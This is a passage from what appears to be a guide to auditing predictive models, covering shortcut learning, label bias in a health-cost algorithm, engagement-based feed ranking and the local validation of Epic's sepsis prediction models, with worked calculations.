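| Both hospitals pooled, ranking patients only by hospital | 0.861 |

The model did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, so the fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 is not good evidence that it failed at the new hospital. The pooled figure of 0.931 was misleadingly high because ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients is usually right, whatever the X-ray shows. An auditor can avoid this inflation by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital.

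An experiment by Zech and colleagues gave stronger evidence that models exploit this clue. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When one hospital's pneumonia rate was ten times the other's, the models did better on new patients from those hospitals than when the rates were equal, but they did no better on patients from Indiana. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, a 2025 study, used a similar design with photoacoustic scans, which combine laser light and ultrasound. When the disease was more common in one sex in the training data, the models came to rely on sex.

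*ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 software framework for finding such shortcuts, lists other clues models have used, including the type of scanner, rulers in the image and chest drains. Doctors use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain could score well on patients who have already been treated and miss those who still need a diagnosis. If the records show who had a drain, the auditor can check the model's true-positive rate on patients without one.

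## Testing whether the predicted target matches what people need

A model that uses no proxies and makes equally few errors for every group can still do harm if it predicts the wrong thing, such as patients' costs instead of their health needs. A platform that wants satisfied users may rank videos by how long it predicts people will watch them. Providers choose such targets largely because they are easier to record than health needs or satisfaction.

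### Why accuracy does not help

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses and each needs $10,000 of care a year. One receives all of it. The other has no car and can't take time off work, so receives only $8,000 of care. A perfect cost model predicts $10,000 and $8,000, so it gives the second patient a lower priority. Better data would not change this, because its cost predictions are already correct.

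The same arithmetic applies to groups. If members of a group receive a fraction *a* of the care they need, then

cost = *a* × need, so need = cost ÷ *a*

With *a* = 1 for group A and 0.8 for group B, a patient from group B must need 1.25 times as much care as one from group A to get the same score. An auditor who uses recorded costs as the label will still find the scores calibrated in both groups.

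### Five steps for testing a target

1. Name the ideal target. The auditor should ask the people affected, as well as the deployer, what the decision is for, and write down the answer before seeing any results. A care programme could be for the people who are most ill, those most likely to get worse, or those whom a nurse could help most, and these may be different patients.
2. Find out what the model predicts. The documentation or the sales material may state it. If not, the auditor can compare the scores with several recorded outcomes. If equal scores correspond to equal costs in every group but to different levels of illness, the model probably predicts cost.
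3. Obtain an independent measure of the ideal target, one that is free of the distortion in the target variable. A blood test is better than a bill, because the result doesn't depend on how much treatment the patient received.
4. Compare groups at equal scores. Let *H* be the measured need and *R* the score. The test is whether the average of *H* for a given *R* is the same in each group.
5. Simulate decisions under a better target. The auditor ranks the same people by the alternative target, or by a new model trained to predict it, keeps the number of places fixed, and counts who gains and who loses a place.

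### The health-cost algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), tested a commercial model that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The model predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th.

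The researchers worked with the hospital and had no contact with the provider until they had finished their analysis. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and linked each score to insurance claims and medical records. They measured need mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, but also used blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. Comparing scores with later health would have been misleading if the programme had made high-scoring patients much healthier, so they checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

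The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

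The cause was lower spending on equally ill Black patients. Their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the study had insurance. Spending on Black patients was lower for specialists and hospital surgery, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The number of recorded conditions may understate the gap in illness, because Black patients had fewer outpatient visits and so fewer chances to be diagnosed.

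To estimate how the gap affected decisions, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They took the patients above the 97th percentile and repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient with a sicker Black patient from below the cut-off, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These figures, the study's best known, are easy to misread. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the increase came from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model would have to predict. It also replaced White patients only with Black patients, even if a White patient below the cut-off was just as ill.

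Retraining had a smaller effect. The researchers trained three new models the same way, each on a different target, and looked at the top 3% of patients in each model's ranking.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
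| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target but reasonably well on the others, so a provider could defend any of the three on overall accuracy. But the Black share of the top group was almost twice as high with one target as with another.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. A deployer therefore can't assume that human review will make up for a wrong target.

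### What changed after the audit

The provider repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and the training process stayed the same, so the improvement came from changing the target alone. When the paper appeared, this was still an experiment, and the researchers hoped it would lead to changes in a future version of the product.

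In October 2019, New York's health and financial services departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business makes the model, Impact Pro. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the departments called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company to stop using the model unless it could show that the model did not discriminate. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that UnitedHealth defended the product.

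The case has also influenced how researchers assess other health models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses it as an example of label bias, the usual name for this problem, and includes a check of whether each model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

### Why fewer inputs can serve need better

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the target variable is biased, an extra input can make a model better at predicting that variable but worse at predicting the ideal target. Providers often assume instead that an extra input can only help, because a model can ignore it if it is useless.

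Their main example is a model that predicts arrests when the court wants to know about crime. Suppose two districts each have equal numbers of frequent offenders, who commit four offences a year, and occasional offenders, who commit one. Half of all offences lead to an arrest in the heavily policed district, compared with a quarter in the other. The table compares people who each had exactly one arrest last year, assuming nobody's behaviour changes.

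| People with one arrest last year | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are frequent offenders | 33% | 63% |
| Average offences next year | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Average arrests next year | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Where police catch fewer offenders, a single arrest indicates more offending. A model that uses the district as an input correctly predicts more arrests in the heavily policed one, so it gives higher scores to the people who will commit fewer offences. A model without the district gives everyone in the table the same score, which predicts arrests less accurately but predicts crime better.

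More generally, the provider should leave out an extra input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the input is associated with a higher value of the target variable but a lower value of the ideal target, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for predictions that are linear in the extra input. The rule also covers an input that has no relation to the ideal target once the other inputs are accounted for. If the errors in the target variable are purely random, however, extra inputs still help.

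They then used a synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model predicted costs from 150 inputs. The other used 128, all describing current health, and left out past spending, age, sex and race. For any number of places in the programme, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected more Black patients. Among equally ill patients, past spending helps to predict future bills but not need, because it partly reflects who has better access to care. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of past spending, because the larger model also used race, which the commercial model did not.

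This method can help a provider that has only a biased target, but it requires some knowledge of the ideal target. If people in the heavily policed district really committed far more offences, including the district would improve predictions of crime. The paper recommends measuring the ideal target for a small sample if possible, and otherwise testing whether the choice of inputs is still justified under a range of plausible assumptions.

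### Twitter's engagement ranking

Recommendation systems raise the same problem, but their ideal target is harder to define. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. People may reply to a tweet because they value it or because it makes them angry.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this ranking from outside. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan and recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the ranked feed with this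 chronological feed controls for whom people choose to follow. A comparison of popular and unpopular tweets can't separate that choice from the effect of the ranking.

The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations of the chronological feed. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Participants' ratings | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
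| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

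All these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Internal experiments at Twitter had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets, maximizing engagement led to different choices than giving people what they said they wanted.

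The audit measured reactions to single tweets, so it doesn't show that the ranking does lasting harm. Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues that tested Facebook's and Instagram's ranking for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The ranking can also affect the chronological feed, because people may follow accounts that the ranking first showed them.

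### The drawback of ranking by stated preference

An obvious remedy is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this in an exploratory analysis that they had not preregistered. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they selected the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile than Twitter's.

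Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people with a feed that confirms what they already believe. The effect may depend on the kind of group, since Agan and colleagues found in earlier research on Facebook that ranking by stated preference reduced the bias towards users' own race or religion.

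When a reader rated several tweets equally, the researchers also tried choosing the ones without hostility to the other side instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. However, the stated-preference ranking had only twenty tweets to choose from, and half of them came from Twitter's engagement ranking. If it could choose from the whole platform, it might find civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome.

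### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to promote well-being while still ranking by engagement. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it gave these clips a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

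In a sample of 200,000 users, half came from the group assigned to the boost. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in that group and total use 2.18% higher. These averages include everyone assigned to the boost, although only 18% received a reminder. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the ranking system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would watch, and that when these users watched the reminders, the system learned from it and changed their feeds. As evidence, they found that the share of games, anime and sports videos in the feeds rose and stayed higher after the campaign, while live-stream viewing, which the boost did not affect, didn't change. Their explanation is plausible but not established, because they could not fully rule out that the clips acted as advertising. They also expected the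 share of celebrity videos to rise most for users who had previously seen a moderate number, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The paper describes the result as a better match between users and content. That is reasonable if watching more means a better match, but the experiment measured only use, not how long people slept or whether they later wished they had stopped earlier. An auditor of such a campaign should measure one of these outcomes directly and keep measuring it for weeks after the campaign ends, because the ranking system may still be responding to the campaign.

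### What clicks leave out

Engagement data may also miss how much people value what they choose. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show this with a mathematical model in which a user repeatedly sees two items and picks one or neither. Suppose popular items have a basic value of 1 to everyone, while niche items are worth 999 to one user in a thousand and −1 to the rest. Users offered two popular items pick one about 84% of the time. Showing niche fans the items they value can raise their rate to 100% at most, which adds less than 0.02 percentage points to average engagement. This raises the average value to users by about half, but engagement data barely reflect the gain because a click counts the same whether the item is worth 1 or 999.

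When such fans are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never shows niche items, so the platform never learns who wants them. An alternative policy first shows one item of each kind and learns from the user's choices. For a platform that gives future visits nearly as much weight as present ones, this reduced engagement by 0.12% and increased value to users by 53%. For a platform that counts only the present visit, engagement fell by 10.6%. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that a few people value niche items enormously, so it isn't an estimate for any real platform. But the result shows that a provider can't infer from high engagement that its users are getting nearly as much value as they could.

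### The provider's strongest defence

The provider of a cost model can argue that cost is a reasonable target for its customers' purposes. Care programmes are partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs may benefit most. Claims data record costs for every insured patient, whereas any single measure of health requires a judgement about which illnesses to include and how to weight them. Cost was also the standard target in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models by how well they predicted it.

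This would be a better defence of a model that an insurer uses to set its budget than of one that chooses patients for a care programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital. The relevant saving is therefore in avoidable costs. The model trained on total costs captured 18.7% of these, compared with 21.5% for the model trained on avoidable costs and 18.2% for the model trained on chronic conditions. In this hospital's data, a provider that switched from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions would have lost almost none of the savings that could justify the original target.

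A platform can argue that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they say. Survey answers are scarce, and people may claim to want serious news while watching something else. Twitter's users could switch to the chronological feed, and those in the audit slightly preferred the ranked one overall. This defence is stronger than the hospital provider's, because no objective measure, like a blood test for illness, can show that users are wrong about what they enjoy. But people also keep default settings out of habit, and they spend some of their time on a platform angry. The short-video platform's own campaign also weakens the argument, because it treated some late-night viewing as unhealthy.

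### Whose welfare, and how to measure it

A better target usually helps some people and leaves others worse off. A care programme has a fixed number of places, so choosing patients by illness takes places from people with high costs and fewer conditions. Illness may not be the ideal target either, because some patients may be too ill for extra appointments to help. To test hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, an auditor would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme, preferably with places assigned at random.

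A platform's feed affects some people who never see it. A reader may be happy to see attacks on political opponents, but a survey of that reader leaves out the opponents. A single user's interests can also conflict, as when someone enjoys watching videos at 2 a.m. and regrets it at work the next day.

| Measure of welfare | Main advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at the time | Separates what people want from what they click on | People may give the answer they think they should; few respond |
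| Regret reported later | Can include consequences such as lost sleep | People forget most of what they saw; those with complaints are more likely to respond |
| Behaviour, such as returning or switching off the ranking | Covers all users | Habit and default settings look like satisfaction |
| Outcomes, such as blood pressure or hours of sleep | Closest to welfare when the decision has a clear purpose | Expensive to collect and affected by many other things |

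An auditor should name in advance at least two measures of welfare that have different weaknesses. If the measures agree, the result doesn't depend much on how the auditor defines welfare. In the hospital audit, diagnoses and laboratory tests agreed, which makes the finding strong. For political tweets on Twitter, engagement and stated preference conflicted, and an auditor can report that conflict but can't resolve it with more data.

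Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that choosing a target is a policy decision, which auditors should expose but not make. They want every audit of a system with serious consequences to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, who benefits, who bears the errors and how the people affected can challenge it. For public services, they also want contracts with providers to guarantee access to documentation and independent testing. Without such a contract, an outside auditor may have to infer the target variable from the scores.

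## Validating a model at the site where it is used

A model with a sensible target can still predict it badly at a particular hospital. External validation tests a model on people from outside the data used to build it, and local validation tests it at the site that will use it. Published averages are a poor substitute for local validation because performance can vary widely between settings. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies of models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages organs. The average AUC was 0.913, but they would expect a similar model in a new setting to have an AUC anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983.

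### Setting up the test

An auditor can validate a model locally without its code, but needs time-stamped scores and later outcomes from the deployer. The best source of these data is a silent run, in which the model scores real patients but clinicians don't see the results, so the scores can't affect treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. A model made by Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, scored adult patients every 15 minutes during 198,494 encounters (visits or hospital stays). If a model is already in use, the auditor has to work with live scores and any treatment they prompted.

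The auditor should define the outcome before seeing results and without using the model's scores. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. One definition gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89, another gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85, and the third gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94.

The auditor also has to set the time window, or how soon after an alert the outcome must occur for the alert to count as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested an earlier Epic model in two Houston emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Its sensitivity (the true-positive rate) was 14.7% with a six-hour window, but 41.5% when they counted sepsis at any time in the encounter. In half of the successes counted over the whole encounter, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

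The validation report should cover discrimination, calibration, alert burden and results for subgroups. Discrimination, usually measured by the AUC, is how well the model ranks patients by risk. A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. In the Mass General Brigham data, predicted and observed risk differed by about 5 percentage points on average, a large gap when only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only 11% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

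### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations there. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those alerts were correct.

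University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic labeled sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

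In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then evaluated the same version of the model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
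| Only those before clinicians ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The performance in the last row is no better than guessing. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the model in clinical use and found that it benefited patients. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports one study in which alerts led to faster treatment and shorter stays. That finding could be true even if the last row is too, because an alert can hurry the treatment of a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, though it would then be a reminder rather than an early prediction.

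### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can fine-tune it by adjusting its parameters to the hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) collected live scores from 227,091 encounters just after four health systems had switched to the updated model. They counted a patient as having sepsis if clinicians ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and a standard organ dysfunction score rose by at least two points. At each site, they used the threshold that caught 60% of cases.

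| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

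Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The AUCs roughly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site.

The most practical reason for a hospital to test the model itself is to choose its own threshold. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it copied Michigan's 14. To explain the difference between sites, Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The explanation is plausible, but the four sites differ in many other ways, and separating the causes takes further analysis.

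### Why most alerts are false

Michigan's positive predictive value follows from three numbers. In 10,000 encounters with a prevalence of 4.1%, 410 patients have sepsis and 9,590 don't.

- True alerts: 0.60 × 410 = 246
- False alerts: (1 − 0.83) × 9,590 ≈ 1,630
- Positive predictive value: 246 ÷ (246 + 1,630) ≈ 13%

At Michigan's volume of about 270 encounters a day, the model would flag about 51 patients daily, of whom about 7 would develop sepsis.

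The next table keeps sensitivity at 60% and changes the other two numbers.

| Prevalence | Specificity 83% | Specificity 90% | Specificity 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| 4.1% | 13% | 20% | 39% |
| 6.4% | 19% | 29% | 51% |

When an outcome is rare, a difference of a few percentage points in specificity greatly affects the share of alerts that are correct. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's alerts were correct more often because the model flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan.

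### Choices that change the verdict

All these figures count each encounter once, as a success if any score before sepsis passed the threshold, however early. In Oregon, a quarter of the successful alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis, when the patient may not yet have had the infection. Wong and colleagues therefore also treated every score as a separate prediction. With a four-hour window, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and only one in 69 scores above the threshold was correct. One patient can stay above the threshold for hours, so 68 incorrect scores need not mean 68 separate interruptions.

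Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a larger difference in a silent run at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. They argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it used only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it did not count earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The per-prediction method also compared patients at the same hour after admission, which may partly explain why its AUC was much lower than those of Wong and colleagues. An auditor should report both measures, because the per-patient one shows whether the model ever gave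 a warning and the per-prediction one shows how far a clinician should trust a particular alert.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC per prediction dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones. A deployer should test its own muting rule on recorded scores before adopting it.

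Excluding patients from a validation study can hide cases the model missed. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Leaving them out is a fair way to test the model, but they had sepsis and got no usable warning. If they count as missed, sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

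The second version performs much better than the first before clinicians act. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis), the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The fall was larger at Mass General Brigham, where counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. But precision improved, which suggests that the restriction also changed which patients remained in the comparison.

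Even an alert that comes before the official onset of sepsis may be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the same type of criteria that Wong and colleagues used, whereas the median warning at Emory was 1.9 hours.

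Fine-tuning limits what a hospital can learn from someone else's results. All four systems had fine-tuned the model, so the study doesn't show how it performs without this step. Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version and got a similar AUC per patient, but at different hospitals. Fine-tuning also gives each hospital its own model, which nobody else has validated.

### What the fairness audit could not detect

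Wong and colleagues compared sepsis prevalence, typical score and AUC across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance closely followed each group's sepsis prevalence.

None of these measures shows how many patients in each group get a false alarm or no alert at a given threshold. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different error rates, as in the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. Tuttle and colleagues described their sepsis results as similar across racial groups. Sensitivity was similar, at 63% for White patients and 60% for Black patients, but the model raised false alarms for 15% of White patients without sepsis and 6% of Black patients without it. By age, the false-positive rate ranged from under 1% for patients younger than 34 to 32% for those over 69. Real differences in illness may explain these gaps, but a hospital would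 need to know about them.

The labels are a deeper problem, because a patient nobody treated for sepsis can't count as a case. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, and clinicians treat 95 in group A and 80 in group B. The model flags 60% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones, who have fewer recorded symptoms. The audit counts only treated patients, so it would find a sensitivity of 60% in both groups. True sensitivity is 58% in group A and 52% in group B, and the untreated patients in group B most needed an alert.

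Some groups were also very small. Michigan had 32 Asian patients with sepsis and MetroHealth had 30. If a model's measured sensitivity is 60% in 32 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 77%.

### When a model changes its own labels

Live scores can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because the definition of sepsis depends partly on what clinicians do. In the Michigan example, suppose alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 5% of the 1,630 false alarms, or about 82 patients, whose organs are failing for some other reason. These patients now count as sepsis cases. The positive predictive value rises from 13% to 17% and sensitivity from 60% to 67%, although the model is no better at predicting sepsis.

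The bias can also make the model look worse than it is. If its alerts prompt early treatment that protects the organs of 50 of the 246 patients it correctly flagged, those patients no longer meet the definition. The positive predictive value then drops to 10% and sensitivity to 54%.

Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis at each site did not change significantly after the switch, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version with the same procedures. Both checks are useful but not conclusive. Extra labels from false alarms could offset the cases that treatment prevented, leaving the total unchanged. The first version's alerts may also have influenced the earlier rate, so it is not a clean baseline.

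The comparison between versions has a related weakness. After the switch, clinicians saw only the new version's alerts while the old one ran silently, so any effect of the alerts on the labels would favour the new version. The new version's lead is probably too large for this effect to explain fully. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

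*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* shows that the data used to define the label can change. After clinicians in one health system began to see the Epic model's scores, antibiotic use and recorded sepsis both fell. Deaths were also lower than expected, so the drop in sepsis may partly reflect better care. But the period with visible scores lasted only four months, and the season or other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the difference.

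A silent run avoids the problem before launch. After launch, an auditor can ask doctors who haven't seen the scores to review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never received antibiotics. The deployer will still need to keep checking, since clinicians may respond differently once they are used to the alerts.

### Stress tests for conditions not yet met

A local validation covers only the patients and conditions that occurred during the test. A stress test estimates what would happen under others.

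The simplest kind of validation holds back whole hospitals or periods from training. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, report that the AUC of the first version of the Epic sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An auditor should therefore hold out the hospitals that differ most from the rest, since a random choice may miss them. To test performance over time, Dutta and colleagues trained the model on patients from January to May 2023 and tested it from March to August 2024. They found no decline from week to week, but the test period didn't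 include a winter, when respiratory infections are more common.

An auditor who can rerun the model can also alter its inputs, for example by deleting blood counts or delaying every laboratory result by two hours. Kamran and colleagues did something similar by building a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, its AUC was 0.60 and that of Epic's first version was 0.62. For predictions made before clinicians acted, the AUCs fell to 0.51 and 0.47. Because the simple model's AUC fell too, part of the drop in Epic's must come from having less information early in a stay, and not only from losing the clues in clinicians' orders.

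A third kind of stress test changes the mix of patients. The AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham covers all patients, including the 68% whom the emergency department sent home, almost none of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A hospital that plans to use alerts only on its wards should therefore expect the model to perform much worse than it did overall.

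The auditor can also reweight results by group. In the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, about a quarter of encounters involved patients over 69, and the model flagged 14% of all encounters. Suppose that at another hospital 50% of patients are over 69, 40% are 34 to 69 and 10% are younger. Applying each age group's prevalence and error rates to the new mix gives these results per 10,000 encounters.

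| Age | Encounters | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 69 | 5,000 | 350 | 235 | 1,497 |
| 34 to 69 | 4,000 | 108 | 64 | 346 |
| Under 34 | 1,000 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 465 | 301 | 1,851 |

The positive predictive value would stay at about 14%, but the model would flag 22% of encounters, so staff would get about 50% more alerts. This estimate assumes that patients of a given age are alike at both hospitals. If the new hospital's older patients include many more people having chemotherapy, for example, the auditor would need separate error rates for them. Reweighting can't provide those rates if the original records contain too few such patients.

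## Explaining why accuracy or fairness changed

A model may do worse at a new site because the mix of cases is different or because the relation between inputs and outcome is different, and the two causes need different remedies. Suppose a diagnostic model gets 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard cases wrong. At the first hospital, 80% of cases are easy, so the error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8%. At a second hospital, only half of the cases are easy, and the model still gets 5% of those wrong but now gets 30% of the hard ones wrong, so the error rate is 17.5%.

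To split this rise of 9.5 points, the auditor calculates the overall error rate the model would have had at the second hospital if it had kept its old error rates, which is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5%. The mix therefore accounts for 4.5 points and the changed relation for the other 5.

The split depends on the order of the calculation. Applying the new error rates to the old mix gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%, so the relation accounts for only 2 points and the mix for 7.5. Both answers are correct. They differ because 3 of the 9.5 points arise only when both things change at once, since a higher error rate on hard cases adds more errors when hard cases are more common. An auditor should choose the order in advance or report both results.

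### Comparing only the cases that both sites have

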